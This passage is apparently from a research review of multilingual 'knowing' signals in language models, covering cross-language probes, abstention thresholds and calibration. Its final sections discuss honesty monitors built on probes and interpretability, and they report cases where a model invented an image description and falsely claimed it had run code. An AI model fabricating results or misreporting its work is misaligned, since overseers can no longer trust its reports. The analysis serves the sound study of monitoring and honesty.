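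If answers do get lost late in the model, probes on the middle layers may miss this kind of error because they read the hidden state too early. At that point the hidden state for the Chinese question about Canada already contains "Ottawa", so a probe would probably classify the question as one the model can answer. Yet the difficulty probes transferred best between languages in these same layers.

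### Names in another script

Models sometimes get a fact wrong in another language because they misread a name. When Aggarwal and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B in English which country Dijon is in, it said France. Asked in Hindi, with the name in Devanagari script, it mistook Dijon for "De Janeiro" and answered Brazil. Across their experiments, models did relatively well in Swahili and Turkish, which share the Latin alphabet with English, considering how little training data these languages have.

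Piratla and colleagues measured how much names matter by inserting names, as written in the language of the original article, into ECLeKTic questions in other languages. This recovered 60–70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models lost when the language changed. Names therefore seem to account for much of the gap. However, a Hindi name in a Hebrew question is also a clue that the answer has something to do with India, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this clue from that of better name recognition.

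A model also doesn't need to have seen a name in a particular script to answer questions about it in that script. Gemini could say in almost every language which body part of the goddess fell at Pavagadh, a place whose name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Across the benchmark, the number of languages in which a name appears online was only weakly related to the number of languages in which the models could answer.

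Unrecognised names are the most promising case for the familiarity features in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a model recognises a name in Hindi but not in Hebrew script, its unknown-name feature should be active in Hebrew and inactive in Hindi, as the tracking test requires. The error about Dijon is harder to catch because Llama mistook the city for part of the name of a much more famous one, so a familiarity signal could well mark the place as known.

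### The same answer with less confidence

Piratla and colleagues think that most of the gap has a simpler description. In their account, the model prefers the same answer in both languages, but its answers vary more in the language in which it didn't learn the fact. If $P_s(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ in the source language, its probability in the target language is

$$P_t(y) = \frac{P_s(y)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{y'} P_s(y')^{\gamma}}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

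A smaller $\gamma$ spreads the probability more evenly across answers. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.80 in Hindi and 20 wrong answers have 0.01 each. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the right answer drops to 0.31 in Hebrew and each wrong one rises to about 0.03. The model is now wrong more than two thirds of the time, but the right answer is still by far the most common. Taking many samples and choosing the most frequent answer would remove the gap between the two languages.

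The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and found that the average answers in the source language and the other languages moved closer together as they included more samples. They estimate that their account fits about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from comparing the average meaning of the answers. The answers from the other 11 languages are averaged together, so a consistent mistake in one language could go unnoticed. Two sets of answers can also agree and both be wrong.

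Questions about years are a cleaner test because the answers are either right or wrong. On these questions, with repeated sampling, the difference in accuracy between the languages was no longer statistically significant in three of four models. But only about 18% of the questions ask for a year, so a moderate gap could remain without being statistically significant.

If this account is largely right, the model's uncertainty would be higher in the languages where it is more likely to be wrong. That is encouraging for error detection and for methods that ask a model the same question in several languages before settling on an answer. Measures based on the variation between sampled answers, or on the probability of the answer's tokens, should pass the tracking test fairly easily. A probe on the hidden states would pass only if it detected that uncertainty, and not just whether the fact appeared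 somewhere in the training data.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, an unfamiliar spelling could make a model less certain. Piratla and colleagues say they don't know what causes the extra variation.

### Scoring the questions where languages disagree

Transfer studies should report a separate score for the questions that a model gets right in only one of two languages. The obvious method is to count how often the signal is higher in the language where the model is wrong, but this can give a high score to a signal that depends only on the language. In the invented example, the model is wrong in Swahili on 250 of the 280 questions, so a signal that was always higher in Swahili would score 89%.

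This problem disappears if we look at how much the signal $s$ changes between the two versions of a question $q$:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q_{\text{Swahili}}) - s(q_{\text{English}})$$

The score is then the AUROC of $\Delta$ for separating the 250 questions that the model gets right only in English from the 30 it gets right only in Swahili. A signal that tracks only English knowledge has $\Delta = 0$ for every question, and a signal that only detects Swahili has the same $\Delta$ for every question, so both score 0.5. A signal that perfectly tracks knowledge in each language scores 1. With only 30 questions in the smaller group, the standard error would be about 0.06 for a signal near 0.5, so a study would need to collect more facts that the model knows only in Swahili.

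No published study seems to report a score like this, although several come close. Ahmad and colleagues take the claims a model judges correctly in English and measure what share of them it also judges correctly in other languages. They also score a probe in each language, but they do not score it separately on the claims where the model's verdicts differ between languages. The similarity score from Blum and colleagues predicts whether a model can recall a fact in another language, but computing it requires the question in both languages, and they did not design it as a signal of not knowing.

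Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) provide the most suitable data in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They asked five open models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English, and sampled eight answers to each question. A fact counts as known in a language if at least 75% of the valid answers are right. Gemma 4 12B knew 10.0% of the facts in English and 6.5% in Arabic, so it knew at least about 27,000 facts in English that it did not reliably know in Arabic.

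Aijaz and colleagues also trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer in three of the models. The probes separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. Each language had equal numbers of known and unknown facts, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the language. But the probes were trained and scored on Arabic and English together, so the results don't show that a probe trained on one language works in the other, or that the signal changes when a model knows a fact in only one of them.

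The models' behaviour differed much more between the languages. When asked about facts it didn't know, Llama 3.1 8B expressed doubt in at least one of its eight answers for 51.5% of them in Arabic but only 5.0% in English. The probe for this model had the highest AUROC of the three, 0.95, so a model can have a signal that researchers can read in both languages and still admit ignorance much more often in one of them.

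The tracking test would need little more than these labels. The step that takes the most compute, sampling millions of answers to find out what each model knows in each language, is already complete. Running the probe on every fact takes less than an hour per model on a machine with eight GPUs.

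## Using the signal to decide when to answer

A developer could use a model's internal signal to withhold any answer that is too likely to be wrong, rather than rely on the model to output "I don't know" in every language. The acceptable chance of error depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and abstaining scores 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is $p - c(1-p)$, which is above 0 exactly when

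$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90%. If there is no penalty, the model should always guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most of the tests developers use to compare models don't penalize wrong answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. A model that guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers who choose models by these scores end up favoring guessing.

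The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. The paper proposes that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess.

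Some training results fit this argument. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderately rewarding "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. But incentives can't easily explain why Llama 3.1 8B expresses doubt about ten times as often in Arabic as in English, since ordinary accuracy scoring rewards guessing equally in both.

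### How well models abstain on their own

Models need an extra rule for when to answer because they don't reliably decline the right questions on their own. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have false premises or leave out necessary information, and others have no known answer. Abstention rates ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical one. Size hardly mattered, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average.

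Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary chat models they came from. It was lower even in mathematics and science, the subjects that this kind of training targets. Giving one of the reasoning models more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model without causing many more unnecessary refusals.

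In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with the scoring rule written into each question. All four abstained more as the stated penalty for a mistake rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model had a negative score and would have done better by never answering. All four did better when they answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. At a penalty of 1 point, this raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.18 to 0.30.

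Small open models seem to respond to the wording of the prompt but ignore the stated threshold almost completely. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

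Moon also trained one of these models, OLMo 3 7B, to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, it answered 1% of the questions. After Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 93% of them. Translating the whole prompt is a much bigger change than adding a sentence, so behaviour learned this way in English probably won't carry over to Khmer.

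There is little evidence from other languages, and it is mixed. On the solvable and unsolvable maths problems used by Zoumpoulidi and colleagues, two Qwen3 models did better in Greek than in English under an ordinary prompt, declining more of the unsolvable problems and fewer of the solvable ones. When the prompt warned that a problem might be unsolvable, all the models abstained much more. Gemma 4 31B and the Qwen3 models then declined unsolvable problems at similar rates in English, French and Greek, but wrongly declined more solvable ones in French and Greek. The effective threshold for abstaining seems to differ by language.

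### Why one threshold fails across languages

The alternative is to keep the threshold outside the model. A program converts some signal into a probability of being right and shows the answer only if that probability is above $c/(1+c)$. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that answers scored 0.5 are right half the time. How often answers with a given score are right depends on how often the model is right in that language.

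In the tests by Kyriakou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of the MKQA questions correctly in English and 14% in Japanese. Take a signal that is perfectly calibrated in English and assume, as in the earlier example with French, that the scores of right answers have the same distribution in both languages, and likewise for wrong answers. Correcting the odds for the difference in accuracy then turns an English score of 0.5 into a probability of about 21% in Japanese:

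$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.14/0.86}{0.38/0.62} \approx 0.27, \qquad \frac{0.27}{1+0.27} \approx 0.21$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the developer should show a Japanese answer only if its score on the English scale is above 0.79. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the cut-off for Japanese answers is 0.92, compared with 0.75 for English ones.

Using the uncorrected threshold in Japanese could be worse than showing no Japanese answers at all. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.77 in both languages, and that each right answer shown gains 1 point and each wrong one loses 1 point. In English, the program would show 198 right answers and 100 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, for a gain of 98 points. With the same threshold in Japanese, it would show 73 right answers and 138 wrong ones, for a loss of 65 points.

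Correcting the threshold stops the loss but gains very little. The program would show about 16 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and withhold the other 974. A signal with an AUROC of 0.77 is useful when the model is right 38% of the time. When the model is right only 14% of the time, the same AUROC identifies hardly any answers that are more likely right than wrong, so the signal has to be strongest in the languages where a warning is most needed.

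The correction makes the strong assumption that right answers have the same score distribution in both languages, and that wrong answers do too. If that were true, the AUROC would also be the same in both. Llama's English-trained probe fails this check, with an AUROC of 0.78 in English and 0.64 in Japanese. The French-trained probe passes it, with 0.76 and 0.77, but equal AUROCs don't guarantee equal distributions. The correction also wouldn't fix the same probe's inflated probabilities in Spanish.

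Llama's measured accuracy of 14% is probably too low as well. In the checked sample, the automatic grader rejected more than a third of the correct Japanese answers. If it did so throughout, Llama's real accuracy would be at least 21%, and an English score of 0.5 would correspond to an accuracy of about 30% or more.

### How many labelled examples a correction needs

To correct only for accuracy, a developer needs to know how often the model is right in the new language. With 100 graded Japanese answers and a true accuracy of 14%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points. The corrected value of an English 0.5 could then be from 11% to 30%. With 400 answers, the range narrows to 16–26%. So a few hundred graded answers are probably enough, if the assumption about the distributions holds.

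If right and wrong answers had the same average scores in every language, the developer could estimate accuracy in a new language without labels. Suppose right answers average 0.60 in English and wrong ones 0.25. If Japanese answers average 0.30 overall, then one seventh of them (about 14%) must be right, because $0.25 + 0.35/7 = 0.30$. But if the Japanese hidden states add a constant 0.10 to every score, the average becomes 0.40, and the same calculation puts accuracy at 43%. The developer needs labels to catch errors like this.

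More flexible corrections, such as isotonic regression, don't assume that the distributions match. Isotonic regression uses labelled answers to fit a rising step function from raw scores to actual accuracy. Moon applied it to P(True) on English questions with a 3-point penalty. For OLMo 3 7B, the resulting threshold scored −0.042 per question with 100 labels, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with 2,540, compared with −0.887 without correction. About 200 labels were enough to beat never answering, though this is one model and the differences are small. At Llama's Japanese accuracy, 200 labels would include only about 28 right answers, so a developer would probably need more labels. Nobody seems to have measured this in a language other than English.

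The labels should also come from questions like the ones users will ask. Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, the twelve model versions then scored below zero on average. When Moon fitted the correction on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the threshold was merely too cautious. Both datasets are in English, and a change of language could easily cause a larger shift.

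### Comparing answers across languages

Some methods decide when to abstain without reading any hidden states. Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, short for Multilingual Knowledge Abstention, asks the model the same multiple-choice question in six other languages and checks whether the answers agree. A separate system translates the question and options into those languages and the answers back again. The program picks the answer most similar to the rest, then works out a confidence score:

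$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq s} w_i \cos(e_s, e_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $e_s$ is a vector that represents the meaning of the chosen answer, and $e_i$ is the vector for each of the others. The weight $w_i$ is 1.5 if the cosine similarity is above 0.8 and 1 otherwise, so close matches count for more than loose ones. If $C$ is below a cut-off, the program abstains.

Duwal tested five models on 200 exam questions in each of six languages, using three sets of helper languages with high, medium and low amounts of training data. The table gives the best score for any model, with and without MKA.

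| Language of the question | Without MKA | With MKA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.245 | 0.420 | +71.2% |
| Indonesian | 0.435 | 0.528 | +21.4% |
| Swahili | 0.285 | 0.342 | +20.1% |
| English | 0.620 | 0.716 | +15.5% |
| Japanese | 0.515 | 0.455 | −11.6% |
| Yorùbá | 0.390 | 0.294 | −24.6% |

Duwal suggests that poor machine translation may explain the loss in Yorùbá.

These scores aren't ordinary accuracy. They multiply the share of good decisions (right answers given plus wrong answers withheld) by the share of questions answered. For a model with accuracy $a$ that abstains at random on a fraction $r$ of questions, the score is

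$$(1-r)\,\big[a(1-r) + (1-a)\,r\big]$$

For small $r$, this is higher than $a$ whenever $a$ is below one third. Gemma 2 27B scored 0.155 in Bengali without MKA, and would score 0.26 by abstaining at random on 40% of the questions. With MKA it scored 0.42, so MKA does better than random abstention, but the 71% improvement overstates how much better.

The Bengali baseline is also suspicious because every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The scoring rule, which compares the meaning of an answer with the correct option, may have marked many correct Bengali answers wrong. The English gain is more convincing, because random abstention wouldn't raise a score of 0.62, and the same model gave the best result both with and without MKA. But even for English, Duwal seems to have chosen each model's cut-off using the test questions.

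MKA needs six prompts where an ordinary answer needs one, plus translation in both directions. It is also weak on facts that a model knows in only one language. If the model places Dharan in Nepal only when the question is in Nepali, MKA would favour a wrong answer if the other languages agreed and abstain if they disagreed, even though the model could answer correctly in Nepali. If Piratla and colleagues are right that languages differ mostly in how certain the model is, such cases should be fairly rare.

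### Asking for feedback in related languages

Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, have the model criticise its own answer. The model first judges three times whether the answer is true. It then writes three pieces of feedback in each of several related languages, and judges the answer again after each one. To decide whether the feedback in language $i$ matters, the method compares two distances:

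$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathrm{JSD}(D, D_0), \qquad \mathrm{TIE}_i = \mathrm{JSD}(D_i, D)$$

$D$ is the distribution of verdicts without feedback, $D_i$ is the distribution with feedback in language $i$, and $D_0$ is the distribution for a coin toss. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are. If NDE is at least as large as $\mathrm{TIE}_i$ in every language, the program uses the majority verdict from those given without feedback. Otherwise, it uses the majority verdict from all those given after feedback.

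With an odd number of verdicts per language, this comparison never changes the decision. If feedback in some language reverses the majority verdict, it has moved the distribution past an even split, so $\mathrm{TIE}_i$ is larger than NDE and the program uses the feedback. If no language's feedback reverses the verdict, both votes give the same result. CausalAbstain is therefore equivalent to a plain majority vote over the verdicts with feedback. Any gain over methods that ask for feedback only once probably comes from the repetition.

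Sun and colleagues measured how often the program made the right decision, by keeping a right answer or withholding a wrong one, in eight languages, including Chinese and Kannada. With GPT-4o, it did so on 73.8% of exam questions, compared with 72.5% for an earlier method that also asks for feedback in related languages. On a test of everyday common sense, the figures were 75.4% and 73.0%. On the exam questions, the program gained 5.5 points in Telugu but lost 2 in Italian. With Aya-13B, it made the right decision on only 54.5% of the exam questions, not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. These figures would be easier to judge next to the models' accuracy, because a model that answers 75% of questions correctly scores 75% by never abstaining.

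With three feedback languages, the method makes 21 extra calls to the model for every question: three verdicts without feedback, nine pieces of feedback and nine more verdicts.

A program can respond to a warning in ways other than abstaining. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) describes detecting which questions a model has failed to understand and translating only those. A similar approach could help with Dharan if the program could detect that it should ask again in Nepali.

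### What an internal signal would add

The main advantage of a probe is that it adds little computation. It uses hidden states the model has already computed, so Kyriakou and colleagues describe their probe's overhead as negligible. Asking a question in six languages or collecting feedback can take several times as much computation. A probe also doesn't depend on a translation system, which matters most in languages like Yorùbá, where translation is weakest.

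The signal could also stop a bad answer before the model writes it. But probes rank answers less well before the answer is written than after, and when the model's accuracy is low, even an AUROC of 0.77 is barely enough to decide when to answer. After the answer is written, a probe should be compared with sequence likelihood, which also takes almost no extra compute.

No published study seems to have used an internal signal to decide when a model should abstain in several languages. Kyriakou and colleagues report ranking and calibration but don't set a threshold and count the answers withheld. Xiao and colleagues only proposed using a probe to decide when to add their hint about false premises. Steering can force a model to abstain, but Itai and colleagues say they haven't tested whether their abstention directions exist in other languages. For future work, Duwal suggests using a model's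 multilingual knowledge internally, without translation.

The missing experiment could reuse the answers that Kyriakou and colleagues collected. Researchers would set the threshold with English labels, apply it in the other five languages, and then repeat the test with 100, 200 and 400 labels from each language. They would report the signal's average score at penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, alongside the scores for sequence likelihood, MKA and never answering. On Llama's Japanese answers, never answering may score highest of these three alternatives.

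## Using the signal to check what a model says about its own knowledge

A model may give a confident answer to a maths problem while its hidden states contain a signal that the problem has no solution. A developer could compare the two and flag every mismatch as possible dishonesty. This works across languages only if a mismatch means the same thing in each.

### Comparing a probe with the answer in English, French and Greek

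Zoumpoulidi and colleagues made this comparison on their set of solvable and unsolvable maths problems. One unsolvable problem describes a town with 1,000 residents and then refers to "each of the 900 residents". Claude Sonnet 5 translated the problems into French and Greek. The researchers checked 100 translations in each language and found that 97 of the French and 95 of the Greek were accurate.

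The models tested were Gemma 4 31B, two sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B, and two versions of that Llama model adapted for French (French-Alpaca) and Greek (Krikri). The standard prompt asked only for a step-by-step solution. A second prompt told the model to first check whether the problem was solvable, and allowed "unsolvable" as an answer.

The probe reads the hidden states of 20 tokens spread evenly over the model's response. Llama 3.3 70B classified each response, from its text, by whether it treated the problem as solvable. Llama's labels matched a human annotator's on 93 of 100 sampled responses. The agreement rate is how often the probe's classification matches Llama's.

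A single probe trained on all the languages was not significantly worse than a separate probe for each language in any of the 16 combinations of model and language. It was often slightly better, perhaps because it had more training data. This is consistent with a shared signal, although training a probe on English and testing it on Greek would be a better test. The probe was most accurate in English for all six models. The largest gap between English and Greek, 0.08 in AUROC, was in Krikri, the model adapted to Greek.

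The table gives the agreement rates on unsolvable problems, first with the standard prompt and then with the one that allowed "unsolvable".

| Model | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.1% → 76.2% | 25.3% → 79.1% | 28.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.4% → 77.3% | 53.2% → 81.5% | 53.5% → 83.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50.9% → 79.6% | 52.4% → 81.9% | 50.6% → 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% → 51.0% | 37.4% → 51.4% | 30.5% → 52.3% |
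| French-Alpaca 8B | 33.0% → 43.4% | 30.8% → 55.8% | not tested |
| Krikri 8B | 37.5% → 41.3% | not tested | 27.3% → 55.6% |

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues call the agreement rate "faithfulness" and conclude that multilingual models are less faithful in English than in languages with less training data. Their evidence is thin. Over all problems and both prompts, Gemma's rates in English (61.2%) and Greek (62.6%) didn't differ significantly. Only Qwen3 4B was significantly less faithful in English (69.1%, against 72.8% in Greek), while Llama 3.1 8B was significantly more faithful in English (54.4%, against 49.8%).

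### What the agreement rate measures

If a model tries to solve every problem, its agreement rate on the unsolvable ones is the share that the probe gets wrong. Gemma rarely called a problem unsolvable under the standard prompt, so its 27.1% in English means that the probe missed roughly 27% of the unsolvable problems and caught 73%. If Gemma had called every problem unsolvable under the second prompt, and the probe's output had stayed the same, the agreement rate would have risen to about 73%, close to the actual 76.2%. Most of the rise could therefore come from Gemma writing "unsolvable" more often, even if it didn't do so specifically on the problems the probe flagged.

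A worse probe can also make a model look more faithful, because the probe misses more unsolvable problems and each miss counts as agreement if the model tries to solve everything. Gemma's probe was less accurate in Greek than in English, which could explain the slightly higher agreement in Greek under the standard prompt.

The large gains for French-Alpaca in French and Krikri in Greek have a similar problem. The table only covers unsolvable problems, but with the second prompt these models also wrongly declined many more solvable ones in those languages.

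A better test would check whether the probe's scores under the standard prompt predict which unsolvable problems the model calls unsolvable under the second prompt. If they do, the model probably had some information about those problems that it left out of its first answer.

Even then, calling the probe's output the model's belief is an inference, because the training labels record only whether each problem was actually solvable. The probe could have learned to respond to wording that often comes with a contradiction, even in problems where the model never detected one.

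### Separate directions for solvability and for the verdict

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) used the same problems in English to separate what a model may know from what it writes. They trained two probes on the hidden states of each of seven models. The solvability probe predicts whether the problem has a solution, and the verdict probe predicts whether the response treats it as having one. The solvability probes had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.87, and the verdict probes had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.94. The verdict is probably easier to read because some of the 20 tokens come from the part of the response where the model is already writing it.

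The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.26 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.65 in Qwen3 30B. Two random directions in such large spaces would have a similarity close to 0, so the two are related but far from identical. Some of the difference may be noise, because two solvability probes trained on different problems wouldn't match perfectly either. Comparing two such probes would show how much of the difference is noise.

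Xiros and colleagues also found that hints in the prompt mostly changed the verdict. When the prompt allowed Gemma 4 31B to answer "unsolvable", the verdict probe alone changed its prediction on 34.6% of unsolvable problems, and the solvability probe alone changed its prediction on 6.6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 18.9% and 17.6%, which did not differ significantly, but a stronger hint did produce a significant difference.

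They conclude that prompting changes what models express more than it changes what they know. But the training procedure would produce some of this pattern by itself. Both probes were trained on responses to all the prompts together. A problem's solvability label is the same under every prompt, so training favors a solvability probe whose output doesn't depend on the prompt. The verdict labels, however, change with the model's answers.

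One of their examples asks how many licence plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, where "the two letters must be the same". Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170. This response scored +0.72 (unsolvable) on the solvability probe and −2.59 (solvable) on the verdict probe. Xiros and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising the contradiction but failing to express it.

A simpler explanation is that Llama may have just overlooked the other condition. It wrote that the second letter had only one option because it had to match the first, and it never mentioned the other condition. The probe's score is also weak evidence. If it is on the usual log-odds scale, +0.72 means a 67% chance that the problem is unsolvable, and 81% of the probe's training examples were unsolvable. Unless the researchers corrected for that imbalance, the score rates this problem as less likely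 to be unsolvable than the average training example.

The steering results are another reason for caution. Steering Gemma or Llama along either direction changed the probes' readings but had no measurable effect on how often the models abstained, so there is no evidence that the "knowledge" direction influences what Gemma or Llama writes. Steering did change how often two Qwen3 models abstained.

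### Stated confidence in seven languages

Models can also misreport how sure they are. Terranova and colleagues compared the confidence models stated with their internal confidence, using 23 model versions from five families. Each version answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages (English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese). The researchers measured internal confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters and the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, rather than with probes on hidden states.

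The letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedging phrases such as "possibly C", and finally stated percentages. But the advantage of letter probabilities depended on the question format. In a smaller test with open questions, the average token probability had a calibration error of 0.54, against 0.49 for hedging phrases. Both had an AUROC of only about 0.56, barely above guessing. The average token probability is therefore a poor standard for judging whether a model's words are honest when it answers open questions.

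The researchers converted hedging phrases into numbers by asking seven to ten native speakers of each language how confident the phrases sounded. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain phrases higher values than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers gave the most certain phrases lower values. GPT-5 mini generated the phrases in each language, so the phrases may also differ in strength. Either way, a monitor that scored Japanese phrases on an English scale would overestimate how confident the model sounded to Japanese readers and could wrongly flag it as overconfident.

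Some disagreement between a model's internal and stated confidence seems to be normal. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two match only weakly on individual questions, across 10 tasks and 30 models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests a reason. Probes on the hidden state just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure of confidence, and the two predictions were largely independent. The paper interprets this to mean that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state. If so, the measures can disagree without the model trying to mislead anyone.

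### Lies, unexpressed doubts and probe errors

A mismatch counts as a lie only if the model uses the information that a statement is false and makes the statement anyway, in order to mislead. Sometimes the model's text alone is almost enough to show this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test that records what the model says without pressure, then checks whether it contradicts itself under pressure. Some system prompts got the model to claim that the moon landing was faked, while acknowledging in its written reasoning that the claim was false. Even this may be closer to playing along than to lying, since the model judged the request to be "low-harm".

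An unexpressed doubt is less serious. The standard prompt in the maths experiments tells the model to solve the problem and give a final answer, which leaves no obvious way to object. A model that detects a contradiction and answers anyway is perhaps too obedient, but it isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. If the doubt comes out as soon as the prompt allows it, a better prompt solves the problem. (The second prompt in the multilingual study also tells the model to look for problems, so it may create new doubts as well as bring out existing ones.)

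The model may also have a signal that its stated confidence doesn't use. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected that a model was reasoning from corrupted input, but its stated confidence didn't show it. The paper suggests that stated confidence mostly reflects whether the output looks plausible. In that case, the model can't report its doubt accurately, even if it is trying to.

Finally, the probe may be wrong, as it could well be in the licence-plate example. Working in several languages makes one kind of probe error more likely. Suppose a probe detects whether a fact is stored anywhere in the model. If the model that could locate Dharan only when asked in Nepali replied "I don't know" to the English question, the probe would indicate that it knew, and the monitor would flag an honest answer as a lie. An honesty monitor therefore needs a signal that passes the tracking test.

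### How many of the flags would be right

Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements about what it knows, and 100 of them contradict its internal assessment. A monitor uses a probe to read that assessment and flags every statement that disagrees with the reading. If the probe is right 85% of the time, the monitor flags 85 of the 100 contradictions. It also misreads the assessment behind 15% of the other 900 statements, which adds 135 false alarms. About 39% of the 220 flags are therefore correct.

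At 75% accuracy, the monitor flags 75 real contradictions and 225 other statements, so only 25% of its 300 flags are right. In general, if a share $m$ of statements contradict the internal assessment and the probe has accuracy $a$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{m a}{m a + (1-m)(1-a)}$$

For half the flags to be right, the probe's accuracy has to equal $1-m$, so the probe must be more accurate when contradictions are rarer. The required accuracy is 90% in this example, and 99% if only one statement in a hundred is a contradiction.

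These errors can also make a model look less honest in one language than in another. Say the probe is right 85% of the time in English and 75% in Greek, and the model contradicts its internal assessment in 10% of statements in both. The monitor flags 22% of the English statements and 30% of the Greek ones, although the model is equally honest in the two languages. If we know the probe's accuracy, we can work back from the share of flagged statements $f$ to the true rate:

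$$m = \frac{f - (1-a)}{2a - 1}$$

This gives 0.07/0.70 in English and 0.05/0.50 in Greek, both 10%. But the correction requires the probe's accuracy at reading the model's internal assessment in each language, which the AUROC for whether a maths problem is solvable doesn't measure. A developer would need independent evidence of what the model had assessed, such as its answers when it is asked directly and repeatedly and has no reason to hide anything.

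### Monitoring at Anthropic

At least one developer, Anthropic, already uses internal signals to look for dishonesty. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, it chose sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and measured how active they were in samples of the model's training transcripts. It flagged a transcript if a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. An automated system then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character. Staff reviewed the most concerning groups by hand.

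Two months later, the monitoring was much broader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports that probes for dishonesty and other concerns ran on every transcript during most of post-training. Anthropic never used the probe scores directly as a training signal. This seems wise, because training on them could reward a model for changing its hidden states without becoming more honest.

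To interpret suspicious transcripts, Anthropic mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which describes a hidden state in words. When someone asked Mythos 5 about an image that a placeholder had replaced, the model described the missing image in detail, and the autoencoder's descriptions of its hidden states repeatedly mentioned fabrication. In another case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run code. The autoencoder's description was that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

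These cases look more like lies than anything in the maths experiments, because inventing test results is much harder to explain as an honest mistake than overlooking a contradiction. But the autoencoder can also make things up. Anthropic cautions that the autoencoder's descriptions only indicate which concepts the model associates with the situation, and don't establish that the model is reasoning about or acting on them. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic applied the method to transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the published cases don't show how many false alarms it would raise on ordinary transcripts.

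Anthropic's descriptions of the internal monitoring also give no accuracy by language, so they don't show how well the method works outside English. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's factual answers in 12 languages using ECLeKTic, but that test evaluates only what the model writes.

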